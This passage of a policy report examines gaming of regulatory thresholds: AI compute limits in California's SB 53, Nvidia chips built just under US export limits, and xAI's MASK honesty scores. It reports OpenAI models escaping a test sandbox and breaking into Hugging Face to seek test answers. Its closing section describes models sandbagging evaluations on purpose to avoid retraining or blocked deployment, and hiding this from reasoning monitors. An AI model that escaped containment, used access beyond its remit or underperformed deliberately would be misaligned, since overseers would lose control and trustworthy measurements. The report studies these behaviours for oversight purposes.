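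Finally, Epoch AI counts training compute differently from European law. It adds pre-training and later training without weighting them and leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the law includes. Epoch AI would put the invented project at 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP, while the legal total is 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP. A chart of its database could therefore show a model just below the threshold even though the provider had counted correctly, notified the Commission and accepted every duty.

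### Capable models below the line

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP because of better algorithms. Claude models were then among the most capable in the world. A legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP for frontier models, if applied to each model separately, would miss most of the models this leading company released that year.

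McCandlish's statement is about most models and doesn't identify which ones. To place a model in the windows described above, an outsider would need its total training compute and a list of the training stages included in that total. Without those, totals of 0.95 × 10^26 and 0.2 × 10^26 are equally consistent with the statement, though only the first would matter in a search for bunching.

The explanation is plausible. If a better training method halves the compute needed for a given ability, a run of 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP can achieve what previously took 1.8 × 10^26. Companies would want such savings even without a law, because computing time is one of their largest expenses. Anthropic also had little to gain from keeping most of its models below California's threshold. If even one Claude model exceeded 10^26 FLOP, the company already had the heavier duties, and keeping the others below the threshold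 would have avoided only the report required for each one. The disclosure is better evidence that compute has become a weak proxy for ability than that anyone held compute down to stay under the threshold.

California's legislature had anticipated part of this in SB 53, finding that models "behind the frontier" may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation, according to the text reproduced by ETO AGORA. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

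The act's best-known failure so far had a different cause. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models used a previously unknown flaw in the system that separated them from the internet to get out, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. They carried out about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a legislative hearing. OpenAI's own account, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, confirms that this happened during an internal evaluation and that nobody had instructed the models to attack Hugging Face.

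At the hearing on 10 August, an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The official was referring to the act's definition of a critical safety incident, not to the threshold of 10^26 operations. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) lists the kinds of incident the definition covers. Most require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any from the attack on Hugging Face. The remaining kind requires no such harm and covers a model that deceptively gets around its developer's controls and thereby poses a much greater catastrophic risk, but it applies only outside testing, and OpenAI's models were in a test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models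 Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the same two reasons.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI arranged the work to fit the exclusion. It was running a real evaluation, and it made the incident public itself. The exclusion makes sense for ordinary tests, in which developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and would otherwise have to report it constantly. It works badly when the behaviour extends beyond the test. Realised harm and the setting in which a model was running turned out to be poor proxies for danger, as total compute can be for ability. California's own review drew a similar lesson. Its recommendations, announced in November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), called for wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies.

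The hearing also showed that the state knew little about which developers were above its thresholds. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said that no frontier company had met the act's thresholds when the act passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If the first remark referred to compute, it conflicts with Epoch AI's data, which had already placed two models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025. Both could be honest readings of the available evidence, because Epoch AI's figures are outside estimates and developers do not have to tell the state when they are below the threshold.

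## Chip performance limits in export controls

Chip makers advertise how fast their chips are, whereas outsiders have to estimate the training compute of most AI models. Since October 2022, the United States has used chip performance figures to decide which AI chips need a licence for sale to China. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, designed products to fit under each of the first two versions of the limits, and said publicly that it had done so.

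### The 2022 limits

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, so a chip's interconnect speed (how fast it exchanges data with other chips) matters as well as how fast it calculates. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip reached both an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and a processing score of 4,800. The interconnect speed counted every connection except those to working memory. The processing score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

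Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, reached both limits, on computing performance and connection speed. It performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a score of 4,992, and NVLink, its connection to other Nvidia chips, carried 600 GB/s. Because the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, lowering either figure was enough to avoid it. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had NVLink cut to 400 GB/s. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach the limits, so a cut that customers could reverse by changing a setting would not have exempted the chip. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's test and could not be programmed to exceed it. In 2023 Nvidia followed with the H800, a version of the newer H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 GB/s.

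This was a real response, since the chips exchanged data more slowly. But engineers can reduce the effect by arranging a training run so that the chips exchange less data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

### Processing performance and density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the interconnect speed test, as the National Law Review noted, and applied the processing limit alone. The bureau kept the limit at 4,800 but changed the metric. The A800, at 4,992, and the H800, at about 15,800, now both needed a licence.

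The new rule also tidied up the processing score and renamed it total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Makers count that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The 2022 definition based bit length on the longest input or output of an operation, while the new one used only the inputs to the multiplication. Under the old wording, a chip that multiplied 16-bit numbers and kept the sum in 32 bits could arguably have had two scores, one double the other. Companies had complained that the calculation could be done in several ways, and the agency agreed.

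Regulators added a second metric, performance density, because buyers could get around a per-chip limit by buying more, smaller chips. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP below 1,600 was outside the controls whatever its density. From 1,600 up to 2,400, its density had to be below 3.2, and from 2,400 up to 4,800, below 1.6. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, only had to stay below a TPP of 4,800.

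Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, was above that. It has 512 tensor cores, the units that do most AI calculations. Each can complete 256 multiply-accumulate steps on 8-bit numbers per clock cycle, and the advertised top clock speed is 2.52 billion cycles per second:

512 × 256 × 2.52 × 10^9 = 330.3 × 10^12 steps per second

TPP = 2 × 330.3 × 8 = 5,285.

The RTX 4090D, which Nvidia released for China in December 2023, has the same clock speed but only 456 active tensor cores:

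456 × 256 × 2.52 × 10^9 = 294.2 × 10^12 steps per second

TPP = 2 × 294.2 × 8 = 4,707.

The chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 98 per cent of the limit. Nvidia advertises 1,177 trillion AI operations per second, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros. The rule disregards that shortcut, so the advertised figure must be halved before it is multiplied by 8, which gives a TPP of about 4,708. Without the halving, the result would be 9,416. Nvidia switches tensor cores on or off in blocks of eight. One more block would have raised the TPP to 4,789, and two would have put it over the limit.

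The 4090D's performance density is about 7.7. A data-centre chip with the same figures would have needed an export licence, which regulators would have refused by default, so the 4090D's legal status also depended on whether Nvidia had designed or marketed it for data centres.

### The products beside their limits

The table compares each product with the limit closest to it and with the chip from which Nvidia derived it. Specifications are those Nvidia advertised, except for the H20, L20 and L2, where they are those that circulated in the trade press. Interconnect speeds include the link to the host computer (64 GB/s for the A800 and 128 GB/s for the H800) because the 2022 rule counted all connections.

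| Product for China | Metric | Original chip | Product | Limit | Product ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | Interconnect, GB/s | A100: 664 | 464 | 600 | 0.77 |
| H800 (2023) | Interconnect, GB/s | H100: 1,028 | 528 | 600 | 0.88 |
| RTX 4090D (2023) | TPP | RTX 4090: 5,285 | 4,707 | 4,800 | 0.98 |
| H20 (2024) | TPP | H100: 15,832 | 2,368 | 2,400 | 0.99 |
| H20 (2024) | Density | H100: 19.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 0.91 |
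| L20 (2024) | Density | L40: 4.8 | 3.14 | 3.2 | 0.98 |
| L2 (2024) | TPP | L4: 1,940 | 1,544 | 1,600 | 0.97 |
| RTX 5090D (2025) | TPP | RTX 5090: 6,704 | 4,750 | 4,800 | 0.99 |

The three data-centre chips from 2024 meet different parts of the same rule. The L2 is small and dense, so it had to stay below 1,600, where the density limit doesn't apply. The L20 has about twice the silicon, so it could reach 1,912 without exceeding the density limit. The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of its processing power disabled. The disabled silicon still counts towards the chip's area, so disabling it lowers density as well as performance.

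Nvidia also seems to have given up much of the H20's potential performance to avoid depending on a regulator's discretion. Under an exception in the 2023 rule, a company could export chips in the next band up to China if it notified the agency and the agency did not object within 25 days. A chip of the H20's size could have had a TPP of almost 4,800 under this exception, twice what Nvidia chose. Nvidia may have had other reasons, but it seems to have preferred a slower chip that it was certain it could sell.

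Nvidia gave up 85 per cent of the H100's processing performance to keep selling in a market that brought it about $17 billion in the 2025 financial year.

### Why nobody needs a density test

Researchers need a density test when they can't see why individual cases fall where they do relative to a threshold. They don't need one to explain the A800 or the RTX 4090D, because Nvidia named the export rules as the reason for the A800 and said it had designed the RTX 4090D to comply with them.

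The table also shows what the product would have been without the rule, which bunching studies have to estimate. For the A800, that product is the A100, which Nvidia kept selling elsewhere. Comparing the two chips directly shows that the rule reduced interconnect speed for Chinese buyers by 200 GB/s and left processing speed unchanged.

A statistical test would work poorly on these products. There are only seven, all from one company, and the two oldest are 12 and 23 per cent below their limit, so a narrow window around the threshold would miss both. A wider window would also include AMD's MI325X, even though officials appear to have set the 2026 limit to fit that chip. The MI325X is as close to the 2026 limit as the RTX 5090D was to the 2023 one.

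### From the H20 to remote access

The 2023 limits restricted calculation speed, and the H20 was strong in nearly everything else. It matched the H100's NVLink speed of 900 GB/s, which the rules no longer limited, and could read 4.0 terabytes per second (TB/s) from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Its fast memory suits it to running trained models, because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each word, and this often takes longer than the calculation.

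In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect speed or a combination of the two. This changed the metric again and restored interconnect speed as a criterion, this time through a notice to the company instead of a published rule. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments. By August the government had agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

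The next revision, in January 2026, raised the level and allowed case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s. According to JD Supra, this carried out President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell the much faster H200 to China for a 25 per cent fee. Introl lists the H200's TPP as 15,832 and its memory bandwidth as 4.8 TB/s, each about three-quarters of the limit. A critical essay, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*, calls the H200 six times more powerful than the H20. That is about right for processing, where the ratio is 6.7, but the H200's memory bandwidth is only 1.2 times the H20's.

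The conditions attached to the new limits make it hard to export another chip like the A800, which was made for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the chip to have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and caps shipments to China at half of what the company has shipped to American customers. A model made only for China has no American sales, so its quota would be zero. The applicant must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch.

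Under the 2022 and 2023 rules, regulators took a chip's speed to be the highest figure its maker claimed in a manual or brochure. Now an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before the shipment leaves the country.

In November 2026 the government began restricting the rental of export-controlled chips in foreign data centres, a practice regulators had described and asked for comments on in the 2023 rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide companies based in China with more than 12 million TPP in total, the equivalent of about 758 H200s or 5,070 H20s.

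Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Two sites that each rent 400 H200s to Chinese companies therefore exceed the limit only if they are linked. Morrison Foerster advises operators to check whether regulators could add their sites together, and to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

This threshold will be much harder to study than the earlier ones. Anyone can calculate a chip's TPP from its published specifications, but data centres don't publish how much capacity they rent to Chinese companies or which of their sites share work. So outsiders probably won't know if operators settle at 11.9 million TPP.

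### Gaming or compliance

Nvidia has a good case that it simply complied with the rules. Regulators publish exact limits so that companies know what they may sell, and the 2023 text described the original controls as a "calibrated approach" that was not meant to interfere unduly with trade. Nvidia did not hide the redesigns, and said it had consulted the government while developing the RTX 4090D. The chips were slower on the metrics used in the rules. Regulators rewrote the limits after deciding that they allowed too much.

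Critics can answer that the rules were meant to hold back China's ability to develop advanced AI, and that Nvidia looked for the easiest way to meet the limits while preserving as much of that ability as it could. For example, the RTX 5090D has as many graphics cores as the card sold elsewhere, and Nvidia reduced only its AI performance, to 99 per cent of the limit. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line and it still enabled China to do AI, she would put it under export controls the next day.

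Nvidia changed a metric because of what the threshold triggered, which is gaming in this report's sense, but it broke no rule. A more useful test is how much of the restricted capability each product kept. The A800 and H800 kept all their processing speed and, by the regulators' own account of such chips, nearly all their value for training, so they largely defeated the 2022 rule. The RTX 4090D undermined the 2023 rule much less, since regulators had deliberately left room for video-gaming cards.

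It is harder to judge whether the H20 complied with the purpose of the rule as well as its wording. If the aim was to limit training, it did, because it lacked most of what training needs. The 2023 text is mainly about training, but it also mentions China's deployment of AI models, and the H20 was excellent for deployment.

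## Safety-test scores near a cutoff

Two testers who measure a model's honesty may get different scores, whereas two engineers who calculate a chip's total processing performance from the same specifications will get the same number. A tester has to choose a version of the model, write its instructions and decide how to grade the answers, and the model may answer the same question differently on another day. The tester is also usually the developer, who may need a particular result.

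### One lie in two

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set a numeric limit that outsiders could check. In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on a test called MASK.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues introduced the test in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). The tester gives the model a reason to lie, then compares its answer with what it says about the same matter in a neutral setting, which is taken to show what it believes. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model answers yes in this role but no when asked neutrally, it has lied. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it. The remaining answers include honest ones, evasions and cases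 where the model has no settled belief. Grok 2, an early model, lied on 63 per cent of the questions and was honest on 14 per cent.

The table shows the rates in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card*, *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card*, *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* and *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (all 2025), and in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The last column allows for chance, assuming 1,000 questions.

| Model and mode | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Upper bound (one-sided, 95%) |
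|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 0.43 | 0.456 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 0.719 | 0.742 |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 0.47 | 0.496 |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 0.63 | 0.655 |
| Grok 4.1, thinking | 17 November 2025 | 0.49 | 0.516 |
| Grok 4.1, non-thinking | 17 November 2025 | 0.46 | 0.486 |
| Grok 4.20, single agent, modified MASK | 7 April 2026 | 0.27 | Number of questions not given |

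These figures do not show manipulation. Four of the six results on the original test are between 0.43 and 0.49 and none is between 0.50 and 0.62, a pattern that would look like bunching on a histogram. But the six results come from only four models, all from one company. Even if the results were independent, four results near a limit would all fall below it by chance one time in 16.

xAI also published two rates far above its own limit. It released Grok Code Fast 1, at 0.719, six days after setting the limit. xAI explained that the model was meant for coding, that it did not expect wide use as a general assistant, and that the result therefore raised no serious concern. The framework contained no exception for coding models, so this was a breach of xAI's own rule, but an open one. A company that was adjusting its scores to stay below 0.5 would hardly have left those two in its cards.

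xAI may also have chosen its limit to fit the score, as the 2026 chip limit seems to have been chosen to fit AMD's MI325X. xAI's framework and its model card for Grok 4 have the same date, so the company could have known that Grok 4 scored 0.43 when it chose 0.5. If so, nobody needed to manipulate the score to keep it below the limit.

The motive to stay below the limit grew on 1 January 2026, when California's penalties for breaking a company's own framework took effect. xAI's new framework, dated 30 December 2025 and written to comply with California's act, kept the MASK limit in the same words (xAI, 2025).

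### What chance can do to a score

If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of the situations in which a model might lie, a measured rate p has a standard error of

√[p(1 − p) / 1000].

At a measured rate of 0.49, the standard error is about 0.016, so the upper bound, 1.645 standard errors higher, is about 0.516. Grok 4.1's thinking mode met the limit as xAI wrote it, but its true rate could still have been slightly above one half. A convincing pass requires a measured rate of about 0.474 or less. Grok 4.1's non-thinking mode met that standard, and Grok 4 Fast with reasoning only just did, at 0.47. Because xAI rounds to two decimals, the unrounded rate for Grok 4 Fast could be as high as 0.475.

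Running the same 1,000 questions again would usually change the score by less than this standard error suggests, because a model answers many questions the same way every time. Suppose a model always lies on 420 questions, never lies on 400, and is equally likely to lie or not on the remaining 180. Its expected rate is 0.51, and its score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.007. The standard error of 0.016 is the right one for judging how the model would do on other questions of the same kind.

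Chance becomes a tool once a developer can choose which result to publish. A model with a true rate of 0.51 should fail xAI's limit, but on a single test of 1,000 fresh questions it scores below 0.50 about 26 per cent of the time. If the developer runs five independent tests and publishes the lowest score, the probability of a pass is

1 − 0.74⁵ ≈ 0.78.

Each of the five scores is a correct record of what happened. Rerunning the same fixed questions helps the developer less. For the model in the example above, the lowest of five scores would be below 0.50 about 30 per cent of the time.

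Readers can correct for this only if they know how many tests the developer ran. To keep the chance of a false pass at 5 per cent for a model exactly at the limit, the best of five independent scores would have to be about 0.463 or lower, compared with 0.474 for a single test. xAI's cards contain no sign that the company ran MASK several times and chose among the results, but they don't give the number of runs.

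### Twenty-seven private versions

The best-known evidence of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a popularity ranking run by LMArena. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and LMArena turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and make only one public. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4.

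Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model to see how much luck affected the ratings. One received a rating of 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other companies' models in between. They also estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7 per cent. In their experiment, training on such data improved a model's results by up to 112 per cent on a related test.

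LMArena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that a company that submits more models naturally gets more tests. It also objected that the 112 per cent gain came from a benchmark on which another AI model judged the answers, so it did not measure a gain on the leaderboard. On selection, LMArena said it published a score only for the model the developer released, and that new votes continued to correct that score.

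New votes remove luck over time, so a version that won in private testing only because early voters happened to like it should fall in rating. But new votes don't remove the advantage of choosing the version that voters prefer, which may be one that flatters them. The released model must also be the one that people voted on. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place. LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what it expected from developers. The version that Meta had released entered the ranking in 32nd place.

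Safety scores usually aren't corrected this way, because the developer publishes a result once and collects no new votes. If a developer tested 27 equally honest versions on separate sets of 1,000 MASK questions, the lowest score would on average be about two standard errors below the true rate. If the true rate were 0.53, the lowest score would average about 0.498.

### Choosing the conditions of a test

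When xAI gave Grok 4 Fast a few sentences of instruction to answer truthfully and not to mislead the user, the model's dishonesty rate with reasoning fell from 0.47 to 0.21. That drop is about 16 standard errors, far more than chance could explain. Without reasoning, the rate fell from 0.63 to 0.54, which was still above the limit.

Keeping such an instruction in the product is a real response because the product then gives fewer dishonest answers, but using it only during the test changes the measurement without changing the product. xAI published the rates measured without the instruction as its main results, and recommended that customers who need truthful answers add it. Another passage in the same card suggests that Grok 4 Fast already had the instruction, so a reader can't be completely sure what customers received.

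The framework did not specify which instructions or mode the limit applied to. For Grok 4 Fast, xAI could have cited 0.21, 0.47, 0.54 or 0.63, and each would have been a correct measurement.

A developer that wants to avoid new duties benefits from a low score on tests of dangerous abilities. The easiest way to get one is weak elicitation, which means testing the model without bringing out its full ability. The tester may give the model too little time or no tools, or present the task in only one way. Safety training also lowers the score if the model refuses to answer, even though a criminal who gets around the refusals would have the full ability. xAI therefore removes its safeguards for these tests. For Grok Code Fast 1, it also gave the model tools, including search, because it expected them to raise the scores.

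The developer also chooses which checkpoint to test, a checkpoint being a copy of the model saved at one stage of training. xAI tested Grok 4 Fast on a near-final checkpoint, but ran the honesty test for Grok Code Fast 1 on the released checkpoint. Testing an earlier checkpoint can be reasonable, because safety tests take time and the developer needs the results before it decides whether to release the model. But further training can change the model's behaviour, and a developer with several candidate checkpoints might report the lowest score among them and release a different one.

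Mistakes can have the same effect as manipulation. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its earlier model cards had reported refusal tests in English only, although the test set covered six languages. It disclosed the mistake without being asked. Grok 4's card had given the share of harmful requests answered as 0.00, while Grok 4.1 answered 5 to 7 per cent on the full multilingual set. These figures are for different models, so they don't show how much the mistake mattered, but it could easily have made the earlier models look safer than they were.

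### Changing the test or the limit

xAI tested Grok 4.20 on what it called a modified version of MASK. It described the scoring as before but did not explain the modification. It compared the new model's score of 0.27 with Grok 4's 0.43 and concluded that the new model was significantly more honest, possibly because it followed instructions better. The new model may be more honest, but the comparison can't establish this unless xAI also ran Grok 4 on the modified test, and 0.43 is the figure from Grok 4's original model card.

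xAI also gave no MASK result for Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode, in which several agents work on a task together. It explained that the test replaces the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and that this interferes with the instructions each agent needs. This is a plausible technical problem. It nevertheless left one mode of the product without a score while the framework of December 2025 still made a score below 0.5 a condition of deployment.

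The company, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, changed the grading again in the summer of 2026. The new version, MASK-Rectified, no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reported a rate of 0.67 per cent, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported 1.90 per cent. The second figure reflects a correction made five days after the card's date.

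A good argument for the new grading is that an actor who claims to be Hamlet is not lying, and a model that knows it is playing a zoo's marketing assistant may be acting too. But businesses often give models roles like this, and the tourist who asks about mammoths has not agreed to watch a performance. The choice of definition could greatly affect the published rate, which fell from 27 per cent to under 1 per cent between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from the model and how much from the grading. Scoring one model under both versions of the grading would separate the two effects.

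The question set or the method of averaging must also have changed, because a single run of 1,000 questions can only produce a multiple of 0.1 per cent, not 0.67 per cent.

The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026, two weeks before the date of the Grok 4.5 card, no longer contains a MASK limit or any other number in its place. It refers to risk tiers and safety margins, and bases the final decision on an "overall judgment" of all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI described the MASK result as an indicator for release "rather than a pass/fail result".

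xAI did not give a specific reason for dropping the limit. Since August 2025 it had reserved the right to change its benchmarks, and a limit of one lie in two on a single test was a weak basis for judging whether people might lose control of a model. Nor is there evidence that xAI dropped the limit to get Grok 4.5 released, since 0.67 per cent is far below it. What the model would have scored under the original grading is unknown.

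Without a number in the framework, the company's claims are harder to check. An early revision of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* called the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry "sub-threshold". The model had scored 65.5 per cent on a test of virology troubleshooting, on which human experts score about 22 per cent according to the Grok 4 card. A reader can't tell how far below the threshold that is, or what score would have been above it.

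### Triggers in words

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have mostly relied on written capability triggers, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company has to add safeguards. One trigger in the Anthropic policy in force in May 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 similarly described its "High" level for biology as meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels".

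A company judges whether a model has reached such a trigger from several tests and expert opinions, not from a single score. This judgement can favour caution. Anthropic added its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model had crossed the trigger, because it could no longer rule this out. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice as much as that level requires. Google DeepMind sets alert levels below its critical ones, and reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert level for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

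A trigger defined in words protects against some of the gaming that is possible with a numeric limit. A developer gains little by moving one score from 0.51 to 0.49 if the decision depends on many kinds of evidence. But the same flexibility lets a developer decide that a worrying result is unrepresentative, or that a model's help is useful but not "significant". Outsiders also can't measure a model's distance from such a trigger, so they have no running variable for a density test. Anyone could see that 0.719 was above xAI's limit, but if another company had released a model after an equally doubtful judgement about "significant" help, the public might never have known that the case was close.

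Companies have also changed their triggers shortly before releasing a model. Anthropic published a new version of its policy on 15 October 2024, a week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under the old version, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help triggered stronger safeguards. The new version replaced this trigger with a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities, which called for more testing and faster preparation but did not automatically require all the safeguards. Anthropic presented the new policy as more flexible and informed by its first year of experience.

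OpenAI published its revised framework on 15 April 2025 and the next day released o3 and o4-mini, the first models under the new rules. The revised framework no longer tracked persuasion, which OpenAI said it would address through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, under conditions that included announcing the change publicly.

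The timing is weak evidence of motive. If a company releases a model every six weeks and revises its policy on a random day, the revision has a one-in-three chance of falling within the two weeks before a release. Companies also have an ordinary reason to finish a new policy before applying it to a new model. Stronger evidence would be the release under the new policy of a model that the old policy would have blocked. OpenAI probably did not need to remove persuasion from its policy to release o3, because it had rated earlier models, including o1, as "medium" for persuasion, and that level allowed release.

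### Checking one model

Bunching shows up only across many scores, so an investigator with a single score just below a cutoff can retest the model instead. The most direct way is to use questions the developer has never seen. If the model has learned the answers to the public questions, or its developer has tuned it to them, it should do worse on new ones of the same kind. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tried this with a popular set of school arithmetic problems, writing about 1,000 new ones of matching difficulty. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent, while the leading models showed little sign of having learned the test.

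MASK keeps 500 questions private for this purpose. Near a rate of one half, the difference between the rates on 1,000 public questions and 500 private ones has a standard error of about 0.027, so the private rate would have to be about 0.045 higher for the difference to be significant. An investigator could easily catch a developer that had trained its model to do very well on the public questions, but would probably miss one that had moved its score only from 0.51 to 0.49.

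An independent laboratory could instead repeat the developer's test under the same conditions. Reported scores for the same model can vary. xAI gave Grok 4's accuracy on the virology test as 0.60, and repeated that figure in its card for Grok 4.1, but listed Grok 4's score as 0.55 when it introduced Grok 4.20. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as a new set of questions or a different way of running the test, but xAI didn't provide one.

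When the true rate is close to the limit, repeating a test does little to show which side of the limit it is on. A tester would need about 15,500 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that a true rate of 0.49 is below 0.50, but only about 1,700 for a true rate of 0.47. A guard band can avoid this problem by requiring a result some distance below the limit.

Fixing the test before seeing any results takes away most of the choices described above. The developer would record the checkpoint, the system prompt, the version of the questions, the grading rules, the number of runs and how it will combine them. It could still change the plan for a good reason, but would have to publish the old plan and the results under it. For xAI's limit, one extra sentence requiring the average of three runs on the released model, with the instructions customers receive, would have removed most of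 the doubt about which figure counted. The developer could also let someone else grade the answers, as New York did with its school exams.

Related tests can show whether a low score is an isolated result. xAI also measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken suggestion. From Grok 4 to Grok 4.1, the dishonesty rate on MASK rose from 0.43 to 0.46–0.49, and the sycophancy rate rose from 0.07 to 0.19–0.23. Both rose, so there is no sign here that xAI had suppressed the MASK score alone. The evidence for Grok 4.20 is mixed. Its dishonesty rate fell to 0.27, and one measure of sycophancy fell to 0.04. Another measure, which compares a model's answers to users with opposite beliefs, was 0.35, almost the same as Grok 4's 0.36.

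SpaceXAI published Grok 4.5's results on a test of whether a coding agent reports its own work truthfully. Only 84 per cent of its reports were fully true, which was better than the two competing models in the comparison but looks very different from a dishonesty rate of 0.67 per cent. Both results can be correct, because an agent may wrongly believe that it has fixed a fault and say so without lying. A gap like this can still show an investigator what to examine next, in this case how many of the false reports contradicted what the agent had seen in its own records.

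### Models that hold back

Besides the developer, the model itself can move a score by underperforming on purpose. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, whether a developer arranges it or the model does it unprompted, and it matters most for capability triggers. A low score shows only what the tester managed to bring out, so it can't rule out an ability in the way that a high score proves one.

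Some experiments have used an explicit cutoff. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and documents stating that its developers would remove its mathematical ability if it scored above 50 per cent. It answered 34 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 99 per cent when the documents gave it a reason to do well. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI described a similar case, in which o3 read that scoring above 50 per cent on a chemistry test might prevent its deployment, and reasoned that it should deliberately get some answers wrong. Researchers built these situations to provoke such behaviour, so they do not show how often it happens in ordinary testing.

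Reading a model's written reasoning catches some sandbagging, as it did with o3. Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025) asked models to underperform while hiding it from a second model that monitored their reasoning. The monitor missed 16 to 36 per cent of the cases in which the models succeeded in underperforming. A monitor with that miss rate can reveal a problem, but a company could not rely on it to certify that a low score was genuine.

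The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder trial, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, some of which secretly underperformed on certain tasks, and another team tried to identify the underperforming ones but could not do so reliably. Checking only the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Examining the models' internal activity was more promising, but the first team had given some models other behaviours that caused errors in the simpler methods.

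Training worked better than observation. When the investigators trained the sandbagging models on a single correct demonstration of the task, the models recovered their full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommended this training more for removing sandbagging before measuring an ability than for detecting it. That may be enough for a company deciding whether a model has reached a trigger, because the decision depends on what the model can do, not on why it first scored badly. The method requires correct examples, which become harder to obtain as tasks approach the limits of human expertise.

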